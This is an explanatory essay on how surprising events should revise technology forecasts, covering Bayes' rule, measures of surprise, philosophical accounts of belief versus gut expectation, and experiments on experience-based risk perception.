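# Surprise, Belief and Technological Change: How Far One Event Should Revise a Forecast, and Why Accepted Possibilities Do Not Feel Real

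## How does a surprising event count as evidence about technology?

Belief revision is the study of how people change their beliefs when new evidence arrives, and how they ought to. In technology forecasting, the evidence is often a single event that few people expected, such as a machine working years early, or working at all. Probability theory has a rule for how far such an event should change a forecast. Philosophers and psychologists study a related puzzle, which is why people can sincerely call an event likely and still be shocked when it happens.

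Both problems arose one morning at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. The laboratory's National Ignition Facility fires 192 lasers into a cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, producing X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Researchers had worked for decades towards "ignition", when the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver. In late November 2022 a team that included the physicist Brian Spears put the chance of ignition on the next shot at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the design that held the record. The team showed its graphs to the laboratory's leadership a few days before the experiment. On 5 December the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. Spears recalled in LLNL's account of the work that he was "more or less paralyzed for a few seconds" when he saw the neutron count in an early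 email.

Spears spent some of that pause checking the exponent, because a mistake there would have meant a yield ten times smaller. Even so, the reaction was stronger than the forecast probability warranted. An outcome with a 50.2% chance is about as unexpected as heads on a coin toss, and the yield fell within the team's projected range of two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules. The abstract of a talk about the shot, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, includes the line "we were not surprised by the result", which is right as far as the probability goes.

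The team's later paper in *Science*, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), gives a pre-shot probability above 70%, up from about 50%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* attributes the rise to later changes to the physics in the team's computer model. A probability improved after the event doesn't show how surprised anyone should have been at the time, so 50.2% is the figure to use.

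### What a mental model of progress contains

A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works, which a person uses to predict it. For a technology, it usually includes a rate of progress, a list of obstacles and a set of comparable cases. The fusion team had made all three explicit. Kelli Humbird, who leads the group that built the computer model, told Gizmodo that yields had stood at 10 kilojoules "not too long ago", so the 2021 record was already more than a hundred times higher. The known obstacles included lopsided implosions and stray material that mixed into the fuel because of tiny defects on the capsule's surface. The comparable cases were repeat firings of the 2021 design, which showed how much one design's yield varies from shot to shot. The team simulated the new design with the faults that had spoiled earlier shots and estimated how likely it was to ignite anyway.

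Most people's models are much less detailed. Someone who has heard since childhood that fusion is thirty years away has a model made up of a rate close to zero, a vague sense that the problem is hard, and one comparable case, fusion's own past. The December shot was a real surprise to that person and should change their model.

How a surprising event should change a forecast depends on which part of the underlying model it bears on. The designers had thickened the capsule wall and the facility had raised its laser energy by about 8%, which dealt with obstacles to igniting one capsule. A power plant would have to ignite capsules many times a second, and the facility manages a couple of dozen attempts a year. A reasonable observer could therefore become almost certain that lasers can achieve ignition, but only slightly revise the probability that fusion will supply cheap electricity by 2050.

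### Bayes' rule

Putting numbers on belief helps us say how much a forecast should move. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a person thinks a claim is, so someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most philosophers who work with credences accept two norms. The first is that credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case must add up to 1. The second is that when evidence arrives, a person should lower their credence in every possibility it rules out to 0, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

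The starting credence often comes from a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example in which the odds that a patient is ill, before any test, are the ratio of sick patients to healthy ones. Comparable cases are harder to choose for technologies, and people who choose different cases will start with different credences. Bayesians also disagree about which starting credences are acceptable. Some accept any coherent set, while others also require credence to be spread evenly across certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one.

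Take a new battery chemistry. Suppose that one in five comparable chemistries that got this far went on to succeed. The credence in success is 0.2, or in odds, 1 to 4. The battery then passes a durability test, and engineers judge that a pass is four times as likely from a chemistry that will succeed as from one that will fail. That "four times" is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines the two numbers:

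new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 4, become 4 to 4. The credence in success rises from 20% to 50%.

Counting cases shows why the rule works. Imagine 100 such chemistries, of which 20 will succeed and 80 will fail. If 80% of the future successes pass the test, that makes 16 passes. If 20% of the future failures pass, that makes another 16. Half of the 32 chemistries that pass will therefore succeed.

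*Bayes' rule, odds form* stresses that only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their separate values. Suppose the test were much harder, so that 4% of future successes and 1% of future failures passed it. The probability of a pass would fall from 32% to 1.6%, and engineers would be far more startled to see one. Yet the ratio would still be four, so a pass would still raise the credence to 50%. Failing the harder test would lower the credence only from 20% to 19.5%, since almost everything fails it, while failing the ordinary test lowers it to about 6%.

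The odds form also lets a forecaster compare "progress has doubled its pace" with "progress continues as before" without first assigning a probability to every other possibility. This is useful for technology, where nobody can list every way the future might go. *Bayes' rule, odds form* gives the example of a murder with three named suspects who share 92% of the probability. The comparison among the three is correct however the remaining 8% is divided.

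The fusion shot is a rough real-world example. One assessor might have accepted the team's 50.2% probability of ignition, while another might have thought the design changes made no difference and stayed at 17.3%. Ignition was 2.9 times as probable on the first view as on the second, so someone who had been evenly split between them should move to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the team's method. That is a useful shift but well short of proof. As Humbird put it, "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

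### Improbable events that teach nothing

From here on, a surprise means an observation to which a person's model gave low probability. It might seem that the lower the probability, the more the person should learn, and a famous episode in physics appears to support this. Einstein's general relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight. Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, and the result astonished physicists and greatly strengthened the case for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from this episode the principle that the more surprising the evidence, the more it should raise credence in the hypothesis that predicted it.

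The principle holds only when the observation is improbable under the rival theories but not under the theory itself. The theory made the bending certain, so all of the improbability came from its rivals. Suppose a theory starts with a credence of 20% and guarantees some observation. If the observation had a 50% chance of occurring even if the theory were false, seeing it raises the credence to 33%. If that chance was only 5%, the credence rises to 83%. The more surprising observation is stronger evidence here because the theory guarantees the observation in both cases.

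When a lottery machine draws six numbers from 49, any result has one chance in about 14 million, so by the definition above every draw is a huge surprise. Yet the draw is no evidence about the battery. It was equally improbable whether the battery will succeed or fail, so the odds of success are multiplied by 1 and stay the same. The numbers are also little evidence about the lottery itself. Someone may have rigged the draw for a friend, but if nobody knows which ticket the friend holds, the rigged result could be any of the 14 million combinations, and the one drawn is about as probable as in a fair draw. If the winner then turns out to be the operator's brother, the ratio becomes enormous, because his winning is far more probable in a rigged draw than in a fair one, even though the numbers drawn are no less probable than before.

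Any specific 13-card hand has a 1 in 635 billion chance of being dealt, as Econlib's *Selective Coincidences* points out, yet nobody at the table remarks on it. People do remark on a "perfect" deal at bridge, in which each player receives a complete suit. Philosophy Now's *On Probability and Life's Little Miracles* puts the odds against it at roughly 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 1 and notes that any other specific deal from a properly shuffled pack is just as unlikely. The perfect deal is still evidence of a stacked pack, because a prankster is very likely to choose it and very unlikely to choose an ordinary-looking deal. Even a player who thought that only one pack in a trillion had been stacked to produce a perfect deal should be almost certain of a prank after seeing one.

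Researchers have tried to measure surprise in a way that reflects this difference. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed an index in 1948, and *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) works through part of its mathematics. The index divides the average probability of the outcomes by the probability of the outcome that occurred. A lottery draw scores 1, since every outcome is equally likely. Fusion ignition at 50.2% also scores 1, while a pass on the brutal battery test scores about 60. The index measures how surprised a person with a given model should be, but not how much that person should learn, because it contains no rival hypothesis. A pass on the ordinary battery test scores under 2, yet it changes the credence exactly as much as a pass on the brutal one.

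Psychologists and neuroscientists have not settled on one measure of surprise either. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 mathematical definitions in use. Some measure how badly a prediction missed, and others how far a belief moved. The best-known measure of belief movement is the "Bayesian surprise" of Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) explains it as the distance between a person's beliefs before and after an observation. Its unit is the "wow", a doubling of the credence in one hypothesis. The passed test is worth about 1.3 wows to the hypothesis of success, while a lottery draw is worth none to any hypothesis about batteries.

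Much of what makes technical news vivid is improbable but uninformative, like the particular numbers drawn in a lottery. Fusion ignition came a little after one o'clock on a Monday morning and yielded 3.15 megajoules rather than, say, 3.07, but neither detail should change a forecast of fusion's future. Selection causes a similar error. A reader who follows a hundred unrelated technologies, each with a 1% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. So a breakthrough somewhere among them is likely even if the forecast for each technology was right. An event's value as evidence depends on how probable it was if progress is fast compared with how probable it was if progress is slow. For a single jump, that comparison also requires judging whether the jump is an outlier or the start of a new rate.

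### What people say and what they are braced for

This arithmetic does not explain Spears's few seconds of paralysis. To explain it, we also need to distinguish explicit beliefs from gut expectations. An explicit belief is what a person, on reflection, sincerely says is true or likely. A gut expectation is what the person is actually prepared for, which shows in their feelings, their habits and what surprises them.

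Sometimes the explicit belief is wrong. In October 2024 SpaceX caught the 233-foot booster of its Starship rocket in the arms of a tower on the first attempt. "I admit I did not expect this to work," wrote the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, quoted in Futurism's *Perfect Catch*. McDowell's stated forecast had failed, and Bayes' rule describes how to revise it. Spears had much less to revise. He may have reacted as he did because ignition was new, even though it was not improbable. Barto and colleagues distinguish novelty, which means never having met a thing before, from surprise, which means having expected something else.

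People can also fear something they know to be impossible. The physicist Emilio Segrè watched the first atomic bomb test in 1945. In a recollection that Today in Science History reproduces, he said he believed that for a moment he had thought the blast might set fire to the atmosphere, "even though I knew that this was not possible".

Eugene Wigner's case is subtler, because the event went as planned. Wigner belonged to the Chicago team that started the first nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Theory had convinced them a year earlier that it would work, and somebody had bought Chianti in March to celebrate. In *Thoughts on the 20th Anniversary of CP-1*, Wigner judged that the reaction was "not much of a surprise" to the team. He wrote that they had perhaps realised intellectually, "to some extent", how much it would change the world, "but not truly." This was partly because their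 forecasts were wrong. They expected cheap energy and governments sobered by the bomb, and got neither. But Wigner also thought that the atmosphere had been "too hectic" for what they did know to reach the subconscious.

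## What is the difference between accepting a possibility and expecting it?

Wigner said that the reactor team had grasped the consequences of their work intellectually "but not truly." This is possible only if a person can hold the same opinion in two ways. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what grasping something truly adds to grasping it intellectually, and their answers lead to different predictions about people who accept a forecast but do not act on it.

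A petrol-station owner, for example, might read the industry's projections and sincerely say there is an 80% chance that almost every new car sold in ten years' time will be electric. The same week, she borrows money for fuel tanks that will take twenty years to pay for themselves. She understands the forecast and would defend it in an argument, but she has not acted on it as people normally act on what they believe.

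### Notional and real assent

The English theologian John Henry Newman gave the first careful account of the difference in *A Grammar of Assent* (1870). For Newman, to assent to a claim is to accept it outright, without relying on the premises that led to it. In the section *Real Assents*, he calls assent notional when the mind is dealing with abstractions it has made, and real when images left by experience direct the mind towards things. "Real" here means concrete, as the philosopher H. H. Price explains in the lecture *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent*, so a notional assent can be completely sincere. In Price's example, every schoolchild agrees that the United States is very large, but someone who spends three and a half days crossing it by train feels how large it is.

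Newman gives the example of a letter the Duke of Wellington wrote warning about the state of Britain's defences. It circulated widely and nobody disputed it, but for years nothing came of it. Eleven years later, after Wellington's death, an attempt on Louis Napoleon's life enraged French colonels against Britain, and the public that had accepted the letter eagerly joined the volunteer movement. Newman thought the episode made people imagine what they had until then only accepted as fact. That explanation is incomplete, because the colonels' anger was also evidence that the French might invade, which gave readers of the letter good reason to raise their forecast of an invasion as well as to picture one.

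His duelling example is cleaner. When William Wilberforce urged Wellington to use his influence against duelling, Wellington replied, "A relic of barbarism, Mr. Wilberforce," but did nothing. Opinion turned partly because one tragic duel shocked the governing classes, who must already have known that duels kill people. Wellington had felt the force of the military danger from the first, so the gap between accepting a possibility and feeling its force can't simply be a trait of character, and the same person may have it on one subject but not another.

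In *Notional and Real Assent*, Newman observes that anyone can follow the calculation that puts the stars billions of miles away, even though nobody can grasp a billion. People therefore accept the statement as true while understanding little of what it means. They may similarly accept that a technology will become a thousand times cheaper without grasping what that would mean.

On this account the station owner has given her forecast a notional assent, and an image will move her more than another argument would. She may cancel the tanks when a rival down the road shuts, though one closure adds almost nothing to the national sales projections. Newman thought that hope, fear and self-interest lead people to act, and that imagination only gives these motives something to work on. He also did not think a vivid image was evidence of truth. He wrote that having seen a thing happen in only one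 way causes us to feel sure about it but is not a reason to be sure. He was criticising philosophers who refused to consider miracles, but the remark also applies to the station owner, who has sold petrol every day for thirty years.

Price thought that Newman had overstated his case. Even "a train is standing at the platform" takes concepts to express, so no assent is free of abstraction, and Newman's two kinds of assent can differ only in degree. Mental images can't fully explain the difference either. When Francis Galton asked people to describe their mental picture of their breakfast table, some had no idea what he meant, but a forecast could presumably still frighten them. Pure mathematicians also worry about propositions that nobody can picture.

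### Alief and its critics

Perhaps the owner lacks trained reactions. In March 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, reaching 70 feet out from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors know it will hold, but some are still terrified when they step onto it. A reporter saw one woman gripping the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other.

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler argues in *Alief and Belief* (2007) that ordinary vocabulary has no good word for the frightened part of the walkers' reaction. They believe the floor is safe, or they would not set foot on it. They also have an "alief", Gendler's name for a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move that tend to occur together. Their alief amounts to "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

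Gendler reaches this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. The walkers aren't deceiving themselves or anyone else, since they readily say that the floor is safe. They aren't reacting to a small risk that it will fail, just as nobody leaves a horror film relieved that the monster stayed on the screen. And they haven't forgotten that the floor is safe, since people can act against a fact even while stating it. She once borrowed cash from a friend at a conference because she had left her wallet at home, and while explaining this she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

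Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues that shows how little such reactions depend on meaning. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink from the second bottle, although they had applied the label themselves and it described the contents as not poisonous.

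Higher stakes don't remove the hesitation. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but will do it when late for a train, and he called their state "half-belief". Gendler answers that if her child were in danger at the far end of a glass bridge, she would cross it, completely certain that the glass would hold, and would still hesitate.

The station owner fits Gendler's account only in part. Gendler looks for belief in what people say, how they bet, what they infer and how they behave overall, and attributes flinches and absent-minded habits to alief. That would explain a jolt when the owner first sees chargers where a rival's pumps used to be. It would also explain why she feels no jolt now, since people on a glass floor can see the drop, while she sees only a busy forecourt. But a twenty-year loan takes weeks of deliberate work, and her beliefs should show in that work. If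 all her plans assume petrol, it is doubtful by Gendler's criteria that she believes the forecast.

In *Against Alief*, Eric Mandelbaum (2013) doubts that alief is a new kind of mental state. He poses a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it contains only associations, in which one idea calls up the next (cyanide, danger, avoid), then nothing ties the fear to the bottle rather than to anything else in the room. Mere associations tend to spread. In one experiment, holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, not toward the cup in particular. For the fear to settle on the bottle, the drinker's mind must contain something with the structure of a claim, such as "that is cyanide".

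People also seem to reason from these states. Fans will pay a great deal for clothing that a celebrity has worn, but much less if they hear that someone has washed it since. Nobody admits to believing that George Clooney's essence soaks into a bandana, yet fans are using some such thought as a premise, along with their knowledge that washing removes things. But if an alief has a claim as its content and people can draw inferences from it, it looks just like a belief. Mandelbaum suspects that it is one, held unconsciously and in contradiction to what the person says.

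He also sketches the most promising reply, that aliefs might change through habit rather than evidence. An engineer's report can change what a visitor believes about the walkway, but only repeated crossings will calm the visitor's fear. Gendler's reply to commentators, *Between Reason and Reflex* (2012), makes a related distinction, that a belief can combine with anything else a person thinks, whereas an alief comes as a fixed package. A defender can then grant that an alief contains a claim, provided the claim is rigid, so that the sight of the drop always brings "dangerous" with it. This accounts for the bottle example but works less well for the bandana, where a single new fact changed the reaction. The reply also requires beliefs to respond to evidence, and people often keep theirs despite it.

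The dispute matters for forecasting because the two sides predict different mistakes. If the owner merely has habits formed by selling petrol, she will fall back on them when she isn't thinking. If she unconsciously believes that people will keep buying petrol, she will also reason from that belief, even in careful documents such as a loan application.

### In between believing and not believing

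Gendler and Mandelbaum both assume that there is a definite answer to what such a person believes, but Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks that often there isn't. In one of his examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he must go another way, but he still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. He also forgets to leave early, and asks his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route goes right past the shop.

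Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions. In an example he takes from Gilbert Ryle, a man who believes the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Ben has some of the dispositions that go with believing the bridge is closed and lacks others. It would be misleading to say flatly that he believes it, and just as misleading to deny it. Similarly, calling a man who is five foot eleven "tall" or "not tall" could mislead, so a careful speaker gives his height.

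Being in between believing and not believing something is different from having a credence of 50%. Someone at 50% would hedge, perhaps by leasing tanks for a few years. The owner states 80% but borrows as though it were zero. Schwitzgebel notes that dispositions vary along so many dimensions that a single number often can't describe them. On his account, we should expect mixed behavior, such as the owner warning her son not to go into the business but still ordering the tanks.

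Darrell Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, keeps numerical degrees of belief but lets them change with context. People who declare that death is not bad, and later tremble when it comes close, may have had one degree of belief when safe and another when in danger. On this account, the owner's degree of belief would be 80% at an industry conference and far lower at the bank. Asking her at the bank could test this, although the question might remind her of the conference.

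Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum liken Schwitzgebel's view to behaviourism, because on that view a person who learns something acquires only dispositions to respond, with no underlying mental structure. A complete list of what Ben does and fails to do would still not explain why he behaves that way. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends his view partly on ethical grounds. He argues that defining belief by how people act and react keeps attention on what matters and encourages them to examine themselves. That is a reason to use the word "belief" strictly, but it does little to explain what would get the owner to cancel her order.

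### A premise for plans, or a guide to what one will see

L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance suggests a remedy. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) treats belief as a passive feeling that something is true and acceptance as an active policy. In a passage quoted in *Mind and Supermind*, Cohen defines accepting a claim as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, so that it serves as a premise in deciding what to do or think. He asks which of the two a jury's verdict should declare. A juror who has heard an inadmissible confession may be unable to stop feeling that the defendant is guilty, but may still disregard the confession and vote to acquit.

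The station owner accepts the forecast in the everyday sense but not in Cohen's, because she feels that it is true yet leaves it out of the premises for her loan. Her bank might solve this by requiring every business plan to assume electric cars by a certain date, whatever anyone feels about them. Cohen's distinction also covers the opposite case, such as an emergency planner who works from the assumption of a flood every day but would be astounded to see water in the street.

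In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, argues that a belief should tell its holder what experiences to anticipate. Two people may argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near, but if they anticipate the same experiences, they don't disagree about what happens in the forest. *Belief in Belief* (2007) uses Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors offer to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible, and when they offer to throw flour over it, he says flour passes through it. To have the right excuse ready, he must already know what the visitors would find. He anticipates an empty garage, so he doesn't believe in the dragon, but he does believe that it is good to believe in one.

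If the station owner is asked what her forecourt will look like in ten years, she may describe chargers. Or she may explain that her town is a special case and her regulars are loyal, and making these excuses so early suggests that she anticipates petrol. A person can also anticipate two different things at once. The frightened visitor on the glass walkway predicts that the floor will hold at her next step, while her muscles brace for a fall. Yudkowsky's question is useful for exposing an empty belief, but less useful for finding out what a person with a genuine belief is braced for.

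### Knowing without believing

In July 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, met Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, at the Polish embassy in Washington. The year before, Karski had slipped into the Warsaw ghetto and then, disguised as a guard, into a transit camp. He told Frankfurter what he had seen of the murder of the Jews. Frankfurter, who was Jewish, replied that he was unable to believe him. When the Polish ambassador protested, Frankfurter answered that he had not called Karski a liar, only said that he was unable to believe him, and that there was a difference. E. Thomas Wood and Stanisław Jankowski tell the story in their biography *Karski* (1994), though the wording rests largely on Karski's recollection decades later.

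The exchange is not quite a pure case of knowledge without belief, because an honest witness can be mistaken. Someone who began with a credence close to zero could trust Karski's sincerity and still think it more likely that he had made an error than that his report was true. But as Karski remembered it, Frankfurter pointed to no error and said he was unable to believe the testimony, even though he accepted that Karski was honest. He had therefore not got as far as the station owner, who does accept her forecast.

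In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people know environmental and technological disasters are coming but do not believe what they know. Governments usually blame their inaction on uncertainty and call for more research. Dupuy replies that more knowledge will not help people who already know enough but cannot believe it. He draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When the war came, Bergson was struck by how easily the idea had become a fact.

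Bergson's case is better evidence for Dupuy's thesis than Frankfurter's, because Bergson had already accepted that the event was probable, though he wrote down his recollection some eighteen years later. Inaction is weaker evidence because it can occur without any failure of belief. A government may expect a flood and still not build a sea wall, because today's voters would pay for the wall and the flood would ruin another government's voters.

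### Realization and non-confusion

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes his own experience of this difference in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). At a picnic in 2013, someone from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute brought up the risk that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments, found them strong enough to take seriously and went to work at the institute, but the danger still felt abstract. He associated nuclear war with charred cities and engineered disease with body bags, but he had no image for AI. Late one night he asked someone passing through the office kitchen how to imagine it, and the person answered "whirling knives."

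Many of the people he met were also convinced intellectually, but in their gut they "still expected, you know, normality." At first he took this as a hint that their reasoning might be wrong, but he now gives that hint less weight.

Carlsmith calls the missing step realization, which he describes as "an art distinct from belief". His main example is death. Everyone knows they will die, yet a patient whose doctor says they have months to live seems to learn it afresh. Part of this is new information, since the patient did not know when they would die. But the patient may also gain a new sense of how short life is, which they could have worked out at any time.

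This is close to Newman's real assent, but the images in Newman's examples mostly come from experience or a good description, and nobody can have experienced the future. Carlsmith imagines a young man leaving for war who would say, if asked, that the trenches will be unpleasant and that he will probably watch friends die. The man's forecast is right, but he lacks the detail, and any detail he made up in advance would probably be wrong.

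Such a person may be startled when the event they predicted happens. Carlsmith uses a friend's phrase for recognizing this, "noticing your non-confusion". The more familiar advice is to notice one's confusion, because an observation that feels odd may mean that one's model is wrong. With non-confusion, the explicit belief was right, and the surprise shows that the person's gut expectation had never adjusted to match it. Carlsmith also argues from probability theory that people who can foresee such a change of mind should make it early.

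Carlsmith's examples vary in strength. He had expected language models to improve fast and was still shaken when he tried a new one in 2023, but "fast" is vague, and he may have learned something new from the model about how fast. He had also never pictured simply talking to an intelligent machine, which was a gap in the forecast itself. The clearest example concerns simulations. A friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town resembling the game *The Sims*, where the characters held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith looked at the picture and felt himself move towards thinking that he lived in a simulation too. He would have given a very high probability to seeing something like this, and his earlier agreement with his friend is evidence of that.

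### Telling the two states apart

Bets can expose insincerity, but they measure gut expectation poorly. As Gendler would predict, the visitor on the glass walkway could bet a month's salary that the floor will hold while shaking with fear. People also bet for reasons other than belief. Suppose the station owner privately puts the chance of electric cars at 40%. Betting £10,000 on them at even odds would lose her £2,000 on average, but the bet would pay out just when her business was failing, so she might sensibly take it as insurance. And if a forecast concerns a change large enough to upend the economy, the winnings may be worth little by the time anyone collects them.

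Plans take more commitment than words, so they look like better evidence of what someone expects. But a plan can seem to ignore a forecast without doing so. If the tanks paid for themselves in four years, an owner who was certain that electric cars would take over in ten would still be right to buy them. A better test is whether she would plan differently if she thought the forecast was false. If she would take out the same twenty-year loan whether she gave the forecast a 5% or an 80% chance of being right, it plays no part in her decision. Even then, she may expect electric cars but buy the tanks out of habit, through weakness of will or because her bank lends only for tanks. Psychologists can't yet offer much help in telling these explanations apart, since *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that existing theories have not explained when a particular belief will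 influence behaviour.

What startles a person is the most direct sign of their gut expectations, because a startle is hard to fake or suppress. But people can be startled for other reasons. Spears froze at a result he had given even odds, and parents gasp at births they have awaited for nine months. People can also misremember what they expected, and those who feel afterwards that they "always knew" may never have made the prediction. Finally, a startle comes too late to improve the plans made before the event.

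A mismatch between a person's written forecast and what they do after the event is harder to explain away. Suppose someone records a credence of 90% and the event occurs much as described. Their credence rises to 100%, so the expected value of a precaution that helps only if the event happens rises by about 11%. That could change a close decision, but it could hardly turn someone who had taken no precautions into someone who thinks of little else.

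## Why do changes that people expect fail to feel real?

A person can put the chance of an event at 90%, take no precautions, and then think of little else once it happens. This person had a forecast but lacked something else, and psychologists and economists who study risk have proposed several accounts of what that is. Most involve experience. They tested these accounts on small gambles, electric shocks, questionnaires and floods, so applying them to a new technology requires further inference.

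### Reading the odds and living with them

Parents who look up the side effects of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about vaccination partly because they learned about the risk in different ways.

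They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read descriptions of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 4 points against 3 points for certain. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and knew only that each produced payoffs. They could press either button as often as they liked, seeing one outcome each time, before choosing one to play for money. The 80% gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 88% of those who pressed the buttons. The gamble's only drawback is a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and the second group chose as if that chance were smaller than it was. They were also less likely to choose rare prizes. When the options were a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of the readers chose the 32-point gamble, compared with only 12% of the button-pressers.

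Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student pressed about 15 times in all before choosing. One button paid 32 points a tenth of the time, and 18 of the 25 students offered it never saw that payout. In general, small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a box in which one draw in ten wins, they should average two wins each, but about 392 of them will see fewer than two and about 323 will see more than two.

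The same arithmetic applies to a working life. Suppose an invention that upends daily life has a 2% chance of arriving in any year. Someone with a thirty-year career then has a 55% chance of seeing none in that time, and could easily mistake that for proof that such inventions don't happen.

Later work found a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between the two groups averaged 36 percentage points in the first experiment, but only about 10 or 13 points in the pooled data, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing, and on one measure it almost vanished when both were risky.

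Some critics thought that small samples explained the whole gap. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that people can't give weight to outcomes they haven't drawn, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained in experiments that nearly eliminated sampling error. The remaining gap is the part relevant to forecasting, because people who accept a forecast already know about the outcome.

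Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people give recent draws more weight than old ones, which would lead them to neglect a rare event even if they could state its probability correctly. In their data, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when participants decided when to stop drawing. If people stop once the results look decisive, their last few draws will agree with their choice whether or not they forget the early ones.

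These results only loosely fit the petrol-station owner who puts an 80% chance on electric cars. People who read that an outcome is rare tend to give it too much weight. Those who read that it is likely tend to give it somewhat too little, but they don't treat 80% as zero. The owner also has thirty years of selling petrol to weigh against her forecast, whereas people in the experiments saw a gamble alone on a screen. The experiments also recorded only what people chose, not what would have surprised them.

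### Feeling as a separate response to risk

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that people judge how likely and how bad a risk is, and also feel something about it. The feeling depends on how vividly they can picture the outcome, how soon it will come and whether they have experienced it before, but very little on its probability. When the judgment and the feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling. If this is right, a person could raise a forecast from 20% to 80% on good evidence and feel no different.

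Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers recorded participants' heart rate and sweating during a countdown that might end in an electric shock. People were more agitated when the possible shock was stronger, but not when it was more likely, although they did relax when they knew the probability was zero.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee measured the same effect in dollars. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a brief, painful shock. As the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. Loewenstein and colleagues reason that people picture the shock in much the same way at either probability, and that this picture produces the fear. The result calls for some caution because a companion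 experiment by the same pair, about a kiss from a film star, failed to replicate when the Many Labs 2 project repeated it in dozens of laboratories in 2018.

A card game devised by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues comes closest to showing knowledge without feeling. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but occasionally imposed losses large enough that drawing from them lost money overall. Healthy players and patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex both avoided those decks just after a loss, but the patients went back sooner and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly understood the game and wanted to win. Healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before drawing from a losing deck.

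Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the injury might have done other damage that caused both the missing reaction and the bad choices. They also note that the experimenters designed the game so that bold players would lose. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the fearless patients would have come out ahead. The game therefore supports the view that people can understand a danger without reacting to it, but it doesn't show that the reaction is always a good guide.

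Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, explains why global warming did not yet scare most people. She argues that worry moves people to act, and that personal experience produces worry more reliably than statistics do. In many regions, few people had noticed any serious effect of warming. People also dread hazards that seem catastrophic and beyond their control, but someone who thinks of warming as a slow shift in average temperature may find it familiar and believe they could escape it by moving, for example from Miami to Vancouver.

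Climate scientists were more worried than the public, as this account predicts, and some of them had watched the Arctic change firsthand. But as Weber says, they also had better data and more training in using it. Her paper uses findings from gambling, finance and health to explain why the public was calm about the climate, but it includes no experiment that separates the effect of firsthand experience from that of data and training.

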